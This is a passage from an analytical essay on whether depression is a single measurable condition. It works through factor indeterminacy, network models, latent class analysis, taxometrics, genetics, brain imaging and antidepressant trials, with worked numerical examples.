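The model requires only that $u$ has the right variance and is uncorrelated with every answer. If $u$ meets these requirements, so does $-u$. A second set of scores, $\eta^* = \hat\eta - u$, therefore has the same loadings and fits the answers just as well. The two sets agree on $\hat\eta$ and have opposite values of $u$, so the correlation between them is

$$\text{corr}(\eta, \eta^*) = R^2 - (1 - R^2) = 2R^2 - 1$$

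No two sets of scores that fit can have a lower correlation than this. To calculate it, one needs $R^2$, which depends on the loadings:

$$R^2 = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{1-\lambda_i^2}$$

An item with a loading of 0.6 adds 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 to $S$. With nine such items, $S$ is about 5.06, $R^2$ is about 0.84, and the lowest correlation is about 0.67. With four such items, $R^2$ is 0.69 and the lowest correlation is 0.38. If $R^2$ is below 0.5, the lowest correlation is negative, so people who are above average in one set tend to be below average in the other.

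With nine items, $u$ is typically about 0.4 standard deviations in size. If a patient's answers put her 0.1 standard deviations above average and her $u$ is 0.4, she is at 0.5 in one set of scores, noticeably more depressed than average, and at −0.3 in the other, less depressed than average. Both scores are consistent with everyone's answers to the questionnaire.

Johnson emphasizes that testing more people doesn't help, because the problem remains even when researchers know the correlations in the whole population. The variable $u$ also doesn't need to have anything to do with depression. If shoe size were unrelated to all nine answers, a researcher could rescale it, use it as $u$, and satisfy every equation in the model. Any reason for preferring one set of scores has to come from outside the model, even if, as a realist about latent variables can reply, only one set is true and the answers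 leave us uncertain which.

Indeterminacy matters less if the goal is only to rank people roughly. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* reports that in a wide range of latent variable models, people with higher total scores tend to have higher values of the latent variable. A clinic that wants to see its worst-off patients first can therefore use the total score without deciding between $\eta$ and $\eta^*$.

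There is also a more direct reply, which is to add items. These are the results if every item has a loading of 0.6:

| Items | $R^2$ | Lowest correlation between two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With enough items, the choice between sets of scores hardly matters, but it is hard to find 70 items that all depend on the same factor. A psychologist can ask about sleep in ten different ways, but the answers will be correlated because they are all about sleep, which breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated. Asking about new things may change what the factor is. In Johnson's example, a researcher takes a test with four problems about rotating objects in one's mind and adds a fifth about finding one's way around a town. The factor may still be mental rotation, or it may now be spatial reasoning, and Johnson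 suspects there may be no fact about which. A psychologist who adds the Hamilton scale's questions about libido and bodily health to the PHQ-9 has the same problem.

### Symptoms that cause one another

If the network theory of depression is right, the answers are correlated because the symptoms affect each other directly. Network models therefore link symptoms to each other and need no latent variable.

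Suppose fatigue correlates at 0.6 with both insomnia and poor concentration, and insomnia affects concentration only by making people tired. Insomnia and poor concentration will then correlate at 0.36. A one-factor model reproduces all three correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.6 for insomnia, 1 for fatigue and 0.6 for poor concentration, so the factor is the same thing as fatigue. A loading of exactly 1 would make most researchers suspicious, but a factor model and a model in which symptoms cause each other can also reproduce the same correlations when nothing looks odd.

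Suppose 120 people answer yes or no to questions about the same three symptoms. Thirty have none of the symptoms, 30 have all three, and 10 have each of the other six combinations. If the symptoms were unrelated, only 15 people would have all three. Two different explanations predict exactly the same answers. In the first, there are two hidden groups of 60 people. Each symptom has a 79% chance of being present in one group and a 21% chance in the other, and the symptoms are independent within each group. In the second, there are no hidden groups, but each symptom makes the others more likely. Every pair of symptoms that match (both present or both absent) makes a combination 1.73 times as common. People with all three symptoms or none have three matching pairs, and everybody else has one, so each of those two combinations is 1.73², or 3, times as common as each of the other six.

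Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove a general result of this kind. They start with a network in which every symptom affects every other equally. Code each symptom as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let $s$ be the sum. The probability of a set of answers is then proportional to

$$e^{\sum_i \delta_i x_i + c s^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ reflects how common symptom $i$ would be by itself and $c$ is the strength of the links. The square of $s$ contains the product of every pair of symptoms, which is how the symptoms influence each other. A standard identity turns the square into an average over a new variable $\theta$:

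$$e^{cs^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int e^{2\sqrt{c}\,s\theta}\, e^{-\theta^2}\, d\theta$$

Because $s$ is a sum, $e^{2\sqrt{c}\,s\theta}$ splits into a separate factor for each symptom. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the symptoms are independent, so $\theta$ behaves just like a latent variable. The result is the Rasch model, which psychologists have long used to measure ability from right and wrong answers.

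A third possible explanation is that the symptoms are unrelated in the population, and researchers create the correlations by choosing whom to study. For example, if certain combinations of symptoms bring people to a clinic, those symptoms can be correlated among its patients.

Real networks have both strong and weak links, so an equivalent latent variable model may need several latent variables. *Bayesian inference for low-rank Ising networks* applies the same conversion to networks with uneven links, and the resulting model can also have many latent variables. So if a one-factor model of depression fits badly, that is evidence against a single latent variable, but not against latent variables in general.

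Fried (2021), in *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, shows how easily a model based on the wrong theory can fit data well. Fried simulated answers from 10,000 people using a network of ten variables that affected each other, with no common cause. A one-factor model fitted these answers almost perfectly, with a comparative fit index of 0.996 (1 is best) and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.012 (0 is best). Fried then simulated answers from a one-factor model, and a network model fitted those almost perfectly too. A researcher with only the answers and the fit statistics could easily have chosen the wrong model both times.

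Treating a single symptom can distinguish the common-cause theory from the network theory. Under a strict common-cause model, treating one symptom doesn't change the others, just as cough medicine doesn't reduce a tuberculosis patient's fever. But if insomnia causes fatigue, treating insomnia should also make people less tired. Observing symptoms change without intervening is less informative. Some researchers have found that the other symptoms improve more when the most connected symptom in a network improves than when less connected symptoms change. This finding fits both theories, because, as Fried points out, the most connected symptom also has the highest loading in a factor model, so it would be the best sign that an underlying depression had lifted.

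The network and latent variable theories of depression may be partly compatible. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, note that network theorists often describe depression as a stable state into which a person's symptoms settle. They argue that a latent variable can represent this state even if it is not a separate thing in the brain. This seems a reasonable defense of severity scores as descriptions, but it doesn't establish what would happen if a doctor treated a patient's insomnia.

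Some correlations between symptoms come from the way survey data are recorded. In some mental health surveys, people who deny both low mood and loss of interest skip the remaining depression questions, and researchers have often filled in the missing answers with zeros. *Theories and Models* (Fried, 2021) explains that this creates strong false correlations. Suppose 200 people take such a survey. Half have insomnia and half have fatigue, but neither symptom is related to the other or to mood. If 100 people skip the questions and get zeros, the records show 25 people with both symptoms, 25 with only insomnia, 25 with only fatigue and 125 with neither. The recorded correlation between insomnia and fatigue is 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. Researchers could explain this false correlation with either a factor model or a network model.

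### Testing a causal reading of the factor

A factor can account for how answers correlate with each other and still not be what connects them to anything else. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, call a factor model structural if the answers have no effects of their own and outside causes change them only by changing the factor. Researchers can test this even though nobody observes the factor. Take any two groups of people, and let $d_i$ be the difference between their average answers to item $i$. If the model is structural, then for every pair of items

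$$\frac{d_i}{\lambda_i} = \frac{d_j}{\lambda_j}$$

For instance, parents of newborns might score 0.9 standard deviations higher than other adults on poor sleep but only 0.15 higher on low mood. If both items have loadings of 0.6, dividing each difference by its loading gives 1.5 and 0.25. In a big sample, a gap that large would show that the two groups do not differ only in a single factor, presumably because babies affect sleep directly.

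VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a popular five-item scale of life satisfaction, using answers from about 12,000 people in an American study of health and retirement. Psychologists had long treated the scale as a measure of one factor. The test compared people who died within four years with people who did not. In an earlier analysis, those who scored high on any of the first four items had a 15% to 28% lower risk of death than those who scored low. For the fifth item, which asks whether people would change anything if they could live their lives again, the difference was only 2%. The test rejected the structural model ($p \approx 10^{-11}$). A second version of the test, which doesn't rely on estimated loadings, also rejected it.

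This result is about life satisfaction, but researchers could run the same test on the PHQ-9. A rejection would show that the total score hides differences between items that matter for whatever the researchers are studying. It would not show which causal model is right or make the questionnaire useless. Passing would be weaker evidence, since a factor that passes with one outcome might fail with another. A factor that kept passing with many treatments and outcomes would deserve some trust.

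### Accuracy without a reference standard

Statisticians have a way to estimate tests' sensitivity and specificity when nobody knows who has the condition. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results. The frequencies of the eight must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely. The seven unknowns are the share of people who have the condition and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If the tests make independent errors, statisticians can normally solve for all seven. This method is called latent class analysis because the condition is a latent variable that sorts people into classes.

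Two tests are not enough to determine their accuracy, since they supply only three free frequencies for estimating five unknowns. In *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of infected foot wounds, different accuracy figures fitted the results of two tests about equally well, so the researchers relied on a model with a third test.

The calculation works much like the factor model. Let $\pi$ be the share of people with the condition, and let $J_i$ be the sensitivity of test $i$ plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. If errors are independent, the covariance between two tests is

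$$\text{cov}(y_1, y_2) = \pi(1-\pi)J_1J_2$$

Comparing the three pairs of tests shows which tests are better, and the three-way association provides the information needed to find $\pi$. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

Tests for depression are unlikely to make independent errors, because nearly all rely on what the patient chooses to tell. Imagine 1,000 patients, half of whom have depression. In each half, one in five gives a misleading account. Some depressed patients hide how low they feel, and some exhausted parents who aren't depressed sound as if they are. A questionnaire, a nurse and a psychiatrist are each right 90% of the time about whether the patient's account sounds like depression, and their errors about this are independent. Each is right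 about whether the patient has depression in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. But latent class analysis will put the sensitivity and specificity of all three at 90%, because the two classes it finds are people who sound depressed and people who don't.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes real cases in which researchers could check the error rates estimated by latent class analysis. Three hearing tests had false-positive rates of 40%, 36% and 54% against a reference standard, but latent class analysis estimated them at 13%, 13% and 31%. In another study, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records showed that 26% of those with a D or an F had denied it on the first question, while the latent class estimate was 2%. Graduates who forgot or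 concealed a bad grade on one question presumably did so on the others. Spencer explains that, under fairly common conditions, the estimated error rates will be too low, because the analysis in effect picks the classes that make the tests look most accurate.

A statistician can try to repair the method by modeling how the errors depend on each other. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, that the accuracy estimates depend heavily on the kind of dependence the statistician assumes, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the results which assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of these methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the problem typically persists with as many as ten tests.

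Albert and Dodd later found that if researchers apply a reference standard to even a small share of the patients, the estimates are no longer very sensitive to the assumed form of dependence. That is useful for hearing loss. For depression, however, the reference standard would usually be an interview, and a patient who hides low mood on a questionnaire may also hide it from the interviewer.

### When different observers must agree

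Two psychologists may explain the same answers with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies conditions under which their theories can still be related. In the paper's setup, two observers, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different latent variables. Both divide the observations into the same two parts, which are independent given the value of either observer's latent variable. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

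Alice has this guarantee if and only if she can work out her latent variable from either part of the observations alone. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition redundancy. They use "mediation" for the requirement that the two parts be independent once the latent variable is fixed, and they call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. If Alice can work out her variable from either part, it contains only information that the two parts share. All shared information must pass through Bob's latent variable, or the parts would still be related after he fixed it. So Bob's variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob can use the first part as his latent variable, since fixing it leaves nothing for the two parts to share. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if the first part alone determines her variable. By the same reasoning, the second part alone must determine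 it too.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. The temperature can be worked out almost exactly from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once it is known, observing one portion gives almost no further information about a separate one. Physicists with quite different theories of heat will therefore have concepts from which the temperature can be worked out, provided their theories predict the same observations and account for what the portions have in common.

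Depression items fall far short of this standard if they resemble the hypothetical ones above. A one-factor model assumes mediation but doesn't guarantee redundancy. If nine items with loadings of 0.6 are split into groups of four and five, the four predict 69% of the factor's variance and the five predict 74%. Each group would need about 176 such items to reach 99%. The same shortage of information causes factor indeterminacy. If either group alone determined the factor, $R^2$ would be 1 and only one set of factor scores would be possible.

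Mediation is also doubtful for real symptoms, because insomnia probably still predicts fatigue among people who are equally depressed. A researcher can reduce this problem by keeping symptoms that affect each other in the same group. One group might contain sleep, fatigue, appetite, concentration and movement, and the other might contain low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and thoughts of death. But this grouping may make redundancy fail badly for some people. The woman with the six-week-old baby scores 10 out of 15 on the first group and 2 out of 12 on the second, so someone who saw only the first score would think her quite ill, unlike someone who saw only the second.

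A coarser latent variable may do better. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Two batches of 1,000 flips will give slightly different estimates of the bias, but they will nearly always indicate the same answer to whether the coin favors heads. The remaining uncertainty averages about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and comes mostly from coins that are close to fair.

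Something similar holds for the number of symptoms. Ana, who has eight of the nine DSM symptoms, must have at least three of any four. Dev, who has one, can have at most one of any four. Two clinicians who asked about different sets of four symptoms could still tell Ana and Dev apart. Ben, who has five symptoms, could have all four or none, depending on which four a clinician asked about. So the theorem gives more reason to expect agreement about clear cases than about exact severity, at least if clear cases are common.

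If the conditions fail, two psychologists may still be able to translate between their concepts of depression, but this is not guaranteed. Meeting the conditions also would not show that depression is a common cause of its symptoms. If symptoms reinforced each other so strongly that nearly everyone had almost all of them or almost none, a few symptoms would be enough to tell which state a person was in. That state could be a natural latent even in a pure network, where symptoms cause each other and have no common cause.

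The two parts of the data can come from different sources, such as a questionnaire and recordings of how a person sleeps and moves. If researchers could work out the severity of someone's depression from either source alone, patients who exaggerate or hide their symptoms on the questionnaire would be less of a problem. Agreement between the two sources would be much better evidence of a shared attribute than answers to another 20 questions.

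## Do symptoms, genes, brain scans and drug trials point to one condition?

If depression is a real attribute, different kinds of evidence should converge on it. Researchers have compared patients' symptoms, genes, brain scans and responses to drugs, and many of the results seem to count against depression being a real attribute. But such a result may count against any of three claims: that people with depression share an underlying condition, that a sharp boundary separates them from everyone else, or that present questionnaires and criteria measure depression well. The last two can be false even if the first is true. High blood pressure has no natural cut-off, and a badly fitting cuff gives wrong readings, but blood pressure is still a single attribute that a reading can get wrong.

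### A thousand symptom profiles

Fried and Nesse (2014), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, counted the combinations of symptoms among 3,703 outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. They split some of the nine criteria for depression into separate symptoms, coded each symptom as present or absent, and found 1,030 different profiles. The most common profile belonged to 1.8% of the patients, and 501 profiles belonged to one patient each. Differences in overall severity did not explain the variety. Many patients had other illnesses and took drugs that could have caused some of it.

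Fried and Nesse concluded that these results call into question whether major depression is a specific, consistent syndrome. But a single disease could easily produce this much variety. Suppose a disease has 12 possible symptoms, and each patient has a 60% chance of each symptom, independently of the others. A sample of 3,703 patients would then contain about 2,100 different profiles, twice as many as in STAR*D, and even the most likely profile would have a probability of only 0.2%. So the number of profiles alone is not evidence against one underlying condition, though it is a reason not to assume that two patients with the same total score are in the same state.

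Infections often vary in this way. One person with Covid-19 has a fever and a cough, another loses their sense of smell, and a third feels fine, but a test finds the same virus in all three. Something similar happens in at least some cases of depression. *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, which is otherwise very critical of treating depression as one disease, accepts that the drug interferon can cause loss of pleasure, poor concentration, fatigue and sleep problems. But depression has no test like the one for the virus, so the comparison with infections shows only that its varied symptoms could share a cause.

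If each profile were a separate disease, people who relapsed would presumably tend to have the same profile each time. *Suicidal ideation across depressive episodes*, a nine-year study of patients with recurrent depression, found that symptoms were only moderately consistent between episodes. Insomnia, rather than low mood or loss of interest, was the most stable symptom, though not by much. This fits a lasting vulnerability that produces different symptoms in different episodes. It also fits a person having different conditions at different times, but that seems a less natural explanation when so many symptoms overlap.

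Some of the variation in symptoms seems to come from what happened to people beforehand. According to *Association of Different Adverse Life Events With Distinct Patterns of Depressive Symptoms*, people who could not point to any event that had caused their low period tended to report fatigue, increased appetite and thoughts of self-harm, but less sadness and less trouble concentrating. The same person's symptoms also varied between episodes that followed different events, so differences between people can't fully explain the pattern. The study describes depression as "pathoplastic", meaning that circumstances shape the form the illness takes. A sceptic could equally say that these are several reactions to different troubles that psychiatrists have given one name. Under either interpretation, events probably affect some symptoms directly, not only by making a person more or less depressed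 overall.

Counting profiles can also hide what patients have in common. *Does One Treatment Fit All?* describes about 900 people with depression around the time of childbirth, who had 365 different combinations of 19 symptoms, 237 of them found in only one person. Yet more than 99% of the participants had low mood, and more than 99% had lost pleasure in things. Selection probably explains part of this agreement, since a diagnosis requires low mood or loss of interest, but nearly everyone had both even though only one is required. Opposite symptoms can also both count towards a diagnosis, but they were not equally common. For example, 25% of participants had lost weight and under 2% had gained it.

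### Seven scales and 52 symptoms

Questionnaire designers disagree about what to ask. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), Fried compared the content of seven common depression scales, including Hamilton's. The scales covered 52 different symptoms, 40% of which appeared in only one scale.

Fried measured the overlap between two scales with the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one scale covers 15 symptoms, another covers 20, and they share 8, then 27 symptoms appear in at least one of them and the index is 8/27, or 30%. That is close to the average of 31% for the CES-D, a scale designed for surveys of the general population. Some questions cover more than one symptom, such as a general question about sleep problems. The share of these compound symptoms ranged from 22% to 90% across scales.

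The designers of these scales had different patients and theories in mind. Hamilton rated inpatients and relied heavily on signs a clinician can see. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck thought negative beliefs were central to depression, so the Beck Depression Inventory asks about worthlessness and pessimism. The CES-D asks about loneliness and feeling bothered, which are common in people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Fried and colleagues report that scores on different scales often correlate at only about 0.5. They also mention a study of more than 3,000 patients, carers and health professionals in 52 countries. Many named mental pain as an important feature of depression, but the common scales don't ask about it.

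The official criteria leave out some symptoms too. For *The Phenomenology of Major Depression*, Kendler compared descriptions of depression in 19 psychiatry textbooks from 1899 to 1956 with the DSM. The textbooks described 18 symptoms and signs. The DSM criteria for depression and its melancholic form cover 10 of them, but omit others such as anxiety and slowed speech. Kendler does not think this matters as long as psychiatrists use the criteria as a quick way to recognize depression and don't assume that the criteria are all there is to it.

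All of this counts against present measures. It is much weaker evidence against there being one condition, because seven scales that each covered a different selection of its symptoms would also correlate poorly. Fried and colleagues compare depression scales with thermometers in the seventeenth century, when each maker kept his own standard. Imperfect thermometers helped physicists understand heat better, which helped them build better thermometers. The precedent is encouraging, but a thermometer maker could put two instruments in the same warm bath and see whether they rose together. Psychologists can't test their scales this way, because they have no people whose degree of depression they already know.

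Adding up the answers into a single total makes most sense if the questions measure one thing, but analyses of the Hamilton, Beck and CES-D scales have found anywhere from one to seven factors, and the number can change between subsets of the same sample. The total may therefore combine several things that rise and fall separately. Those things could still be parts of one condition, as heart rate and breathing are both parts of physical exertion, but a clinician who sees only the total can't tell which part has changed.

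### Is there a natural boundary?

Fried and colleagues show that total scores on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, have no "zone of rarity", the psychiatric term for a middle range in which few people score. One might expect such a gap if people either had depression or didn't, as with measles.

The lack of a gap is only weak evidence against two distinct groups, however, because two real groups may not be visible on a graph of total scores. If the groups are the same size and their scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the combined distribution has only one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to detect such hidden groups.

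One of these methods uses three indicators. Suppose a researcher sorts people by how tired they are and then looks at the relation between low mood and poor concentration among people who are about equally tired. If there are two groups, and the symptoms are unrelated within each, the covariance of mood and concentration at a given level of tiredness has the same form as the covariance between two tests in latent class analysis:

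$$p(1-p)\,D_1 D_2$$

where $p$ is the share of people at that level who belong to the depressed group, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the differences between the two groups' averages on mood and concentration. Among the least tired people, perhaps 10% are in the depressed group, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.09. It rises to 0.25 where the groups are evenly mixed and falls again among the most tired, nearly all of whom are depressed. A peak in the middle therefore suggests two groups. If depression is a matter of degree, the covariance should be roughly the same at every level of tiredness.

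Most people in a general survey report few symptoms, which makes the data lopsided and can distort the curve. Researchers therefore simulate two datasets similar to their own, one with a category and one with only a dimension, and check which simulated curve is closer to the real one. Ruscio and Wang (2021) say that safeguards for choosing suitable data and interpreting the results have become standard over the past two decades.

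These safeguards seem to matter a great deal. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 taxometric findings from studies with a combined 533,377 participants. Categories were favored in 38.9% of the findings, but much less often in recent studies. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, examined 317 findings that all came from comparisons with simulated data. Findings favoring dimensions outnumbered those favoring categories by five to one, and mental disorders were no more likely than normal personality traits to look like categories.

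The reviews cover many topics besides depression, so the five-to-one ratio is not the probability that depression is a dimension. The method also compares only two simple possibilities, whereas Fried and colleagues suggest that depression could be categorical for some people and continuous for others. A small group that differs only slightly from everybody else would be hard to detect. Even so, the findings are fairly good evidence against a sharp boundary, though not against one underlying condition, since that condition could come in degrees.

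Without a natural boundary, researchers have to choose where to draw a line, and their choices vary widely. Fried and colleagues report 28 thresholds for admitting patients, from 5 points to 34, across 350 trials that used the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, another clinician-rated scale. A review of 29 trials with depressed adolescents found 47 definitions of remission. One trial could admit a patient who scores 20 while another rejects the same patient as not ill enough, without either research team making a mistake. There are probably many borderline patients like Ben, but clear cases like Ana and Dev don't depend on a natural boundary.

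### Sorting the symptoms again

The DSM groups symptoms by disorder, and most researchers ask about them in those groups. Miriam Forbes and colleagues wanted to know which groups would appear if they ignored that arrangement. For *Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025), they listed the DSM-5's symptoms separately and asked 14,762 people how true each one had been of them over the past 12 months. They randomized the order so that people would not answer two questions alike just because they were next to each other. Forbes and colleagues developed the new groups with 11,762 participants and checked them with the other 3,000.

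Psychiatry at the Margins' *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that the 680 symptom items formed 139 small groups, with 81 items left over, and that major depression was not among the groups. A group counted only if two clustering methods agreed on it. Low mood and loss of pleasure went together, but suicidal thoughts, guilt and self-criticism each formed separate groups. The other symptoms of depression were further away, grouped with disturbed sleep, disturbed eating or cognitive difficulties. Some other DSM disorders did form coherent syndromes.

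Depression may be especially easy to divide into separate conditions because so many of its symptoms also occur in other disorders. *Elemental psychopathology* (Forbes, Neo and colleagues, 2023) found that ten of the 15 symptoms that recur most often across the DSM's disorders were symptoms of depression. Someone who can't sleep or concentrate may have depression, an anxiety disorder or mania, or may be recovering from a trauma.

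But this kind of clustering would probably break up influenza as well. Suppose a survey has six questions each about fever, coughing and aching muscles. Answers about fever will correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about coughing, so a method that looks for very similar items will find a fever group, a cough group and a muscle group. It may not find influenza until it combines these into larger groups. When Forbes and colleagues combined their small groups, several of the emotional symptoms of depression ended up in a broader distress group, along with symptoms of other disorders.

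The time frame also made depression harder to find. The DSM requires five symptoms in the same two weeks, but a person who slept badly in January and felt worthless in October could report both for the past 12 months. The answers contained no context either, so insomnia from drug withdrawal looked the same as insomnia from worry. A survey like this tests which symptoms the same people tend to have within a year, but it can't show which symptoms occur together in an episode.

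The general result does not depend on one survey. *A detailed hierarchical model of psychopathology*, an earlier analysis by Forbes, Sunderland and colleagues, examined symptoms from 18 disorders in 3,175 Australians recruited through social media advertisements and 1,775 patients at an American clinic. Symptoms grouped in similar ways in the two samples, and in several places these groupings differed from the DSM's. Forbes has said that the newer classification needs testing across ages and cultures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reclassifying Psychopathology*. When her team analyzed the symptoms of more than 18,000 people aged 11 to 17, most, but not all, of the broad dimensions resembled those for adults.

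These studies are good evidence that the nine DSM symptoms are not a natural group distinct from other psychiatric symptoms. They are weaker evidence that no condition underlies those symptoms. If one does, the studies suggest it may be broader than depression, perhaps a tendency to distress that also produces anxiety.

### What the genes have in common

Twin and family studies estimate that genetic differences account for about 37% of the differences in people's liability to major depression, a figure called its heritability. To find the genes, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which test whether common genetic variants are more frequent in people with a condition than in people without it. As recently as the middle of the last decade, such studies had found nothing reliable for depression, but *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025)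 combined data from 688,808 people with major depression and 4,364,225 without it, in 29 countries, and found associations in 635 regions of the genome. The genes involved include more targets of antidepressant drugs than chance would explain.

Each genetic variant linked to depression has a tiny effect. A score that adds them up explains 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry, and its AUC is 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest sample of people with African ancestry, the score did not predict depression at all. These results rule out a single faulty gene as the explanation for most depression, but depression could still be one condition, just as height is one attribute even though thousands of variants affect it.

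The study also bears on whether different measures identify the same thing. Its cases came from clinical interviews, medical records, questionnaires and self-reported diagnoses. The researchers estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of methods, which would be 1 if the same variants mattered in the same proportions, and found values between 0.78 and 0.88. A model with one common genetic factor fitted these correlations acceptably, and only one of 570 genomic regions had clearly different effects depending on the method. The researchers took this as support for combining the methods.

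Cai, Revez and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal phenotyping yields genome-wide association signals of low specificity for major depression*, drew a much less reassuring conclusion from similar numbers. They used the UK Biobank, a study of half a million British adults, which let them define depression in several ways. The loosest definitions counted anyone who had sought medical help for depression or a related problem, or who reported having depression. The strictest applied DSM-style criteria for symptoms, duration and impairment to answers from an online questionnaire.

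| Definition of depression in the UK Biobank | Heritability from common variants |
|---|---|
| Said they had depression | 11% |
| Sought help from a family doctor | 14% |
| Met full criteria | 26% |
| Met full criteria, more than one episode | 32% |

In simulations by Cai and colleagues, counting healthy people, or people with other conditions, as depressed lowered heritability. They argue that including milder cases can't explain why heritability was lower under the loose definitions. In the usual genetic model, people have a continuous liability and become cases when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold admits milder cases but does not change how heritable the liability is.

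The loose definitions may be picking up something other than major depression. Cai and colleagues also looked at people who had sought help but had never had two weeks of either low mood or loss of interest, so they could not have had major depression. This group's genetic correlation was 0.84 with all the help-seekers and 0.58 with people who met the full criteria. The help-seeking definitions turned up 27 genetic regions, ten of which also had a detectable effect on strictly defined depression. All ten also affected neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotions), smoking, schizophrenia, and help-seeking without the core symptoms. The other 17 may have shown no effect only because far fewer people had answered the questions needed for the strict definition.

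The two studies found similar genetic correlations. Cai and colleagues estimated the correlation between the help-seeking and strict definitions at 0.81, which is within the range in the larger study. This means that the two definitions share about 66% of their genetic variance (0.81²), but the shared variance need not be specific to depression. A variant that makes people more prone to distress of any kind would have similar effects under all four methods in the larger study, so it would pass the test for consistency. The larger study also had little power to detect whether interviews identified something distinct, because they supplied only 4% of its effective sample.

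Researchers have a practical reason to use loose definitions anyway. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* analyzed 322,580 people and concluded that "broad depression" was the most tractable definition for discovering genes. A large sample with rough diagnoses may well reveal more variants than a small one with careful diagnoses, but many of those variants will not be specific to depression.

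The genetic evidence therefore counts more against brief measures of depression than against depression itself. It also provides some support for the full criteria, since heritability would probably not have doubled if the additional requirements were arbitrary. But the strict definition relied on people's memory of past episodes, and no interviewer checked their answers. Higher heritability also doesn't show that the people who meet the definition have one condition, because traits that are not a single natural kind, such as years of schooling, are partly heritable too.

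### Brain scans

A large German study by Nils Winter and colleagues found little difference between brain scans of patients with depression and those of healthy volunteers, which makes depression harder to measure. The scans covered brain structure, connections between regions, and activity. When the researchers compared patients and volunteers on each measure separately, the two groups overlapped almost completely, even on the measures that differed most. The researchers also trained a very large number of machine learning models to combine the measures, and the best was only modestly better than guessing at telling patients from volunteers.

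This task was easier than diagnosis because the models only had to separate patients from healthy people, while a psychiatrist often has to distinguish depression from anxiety, grief or exhaustion. Even if a model had done well, it might have been detecting only distress.

Errors in the original diagnoses can explain only part of the failure. If 15 of every 100 diagnoses were wrong, a perfect brain test would still agree with 85 of them, which is much better than guessing. The failure also can't be explained just by depression being three or four diseases, because if each had a clear signature on a scan, a flexible model with enough examples could learn to recognize all of them and label them "depressed". More likely, either the brain differences between patients and other people are small and varied, or scans don't detect the differences that matter. A scan averages over huge numbers of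 cells, and two computers running different programs would look much alike at that resolution.

These results count strongly against using current brain scans to measure depression. They also count against the view that depression is one condition with a large, uniform effect on brain anatomy or on the activity of whole brain regions. They don't rule out a shared mechanism at a finer scale, or one that consists of symptoms affecting each other over time. Some researchers no longer start from diagnoses. *Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology* (2025) describes an attempt to group symptoms by how they vary together and by the brain mechanisms they share, which would at least avoid looking for a brain signature of a diagnostic category that may not have one.

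### What changes when a drug works

Many trials of antidepressants have failed to show that the drug was better than a placebo. Fredrik Hieronymus and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the trials used the Hamilton total score. They reanalyzed individual patients' data from trials of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common type of antidepressant, and looked at the single Hamilton item for depressed mood, which the clinician rates from 0 to 4. The drugs beat placebo in fewer than half of the comparisons on the total score, but in nearly all of them on the mood item.

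The Hamilton total also includes sleep, stomach complaints, anxiety and loss of libido. SSRIs can make some of these worse, so side effects may offset part of the improvement in a patient's total when their mood lifts. Items that the drug doesn't affect add random variation. Suppose a drug lowers the mood item by 0.5 points more than placebo does and the total by 2 points more. If the changes in patients' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 on the item and 8 on the total, the drug's effect is 0.40 standard deviations on mood and 0.25 on the total. A trial with 150 patients in each group would then have about a 93% chance of a statistically significant result on the mood item, but only a 58% chance on the total.

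There are several objections to relying on the mood item. Hieronymus and colleagues chose it after the trials were over, and researchers who can choose among 17 items can usually find one that makes the drug look effective. Patients who notice side effects may also guess that they are taking the real drug, feel more hopeful and report better mood. Hieronymus and colleagues later found a benefit among patients who reported no side effects, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. A statistically reliable improvement can also be small, and half a point on a five-level item may not mean much to a patient who still can't sleep or work.

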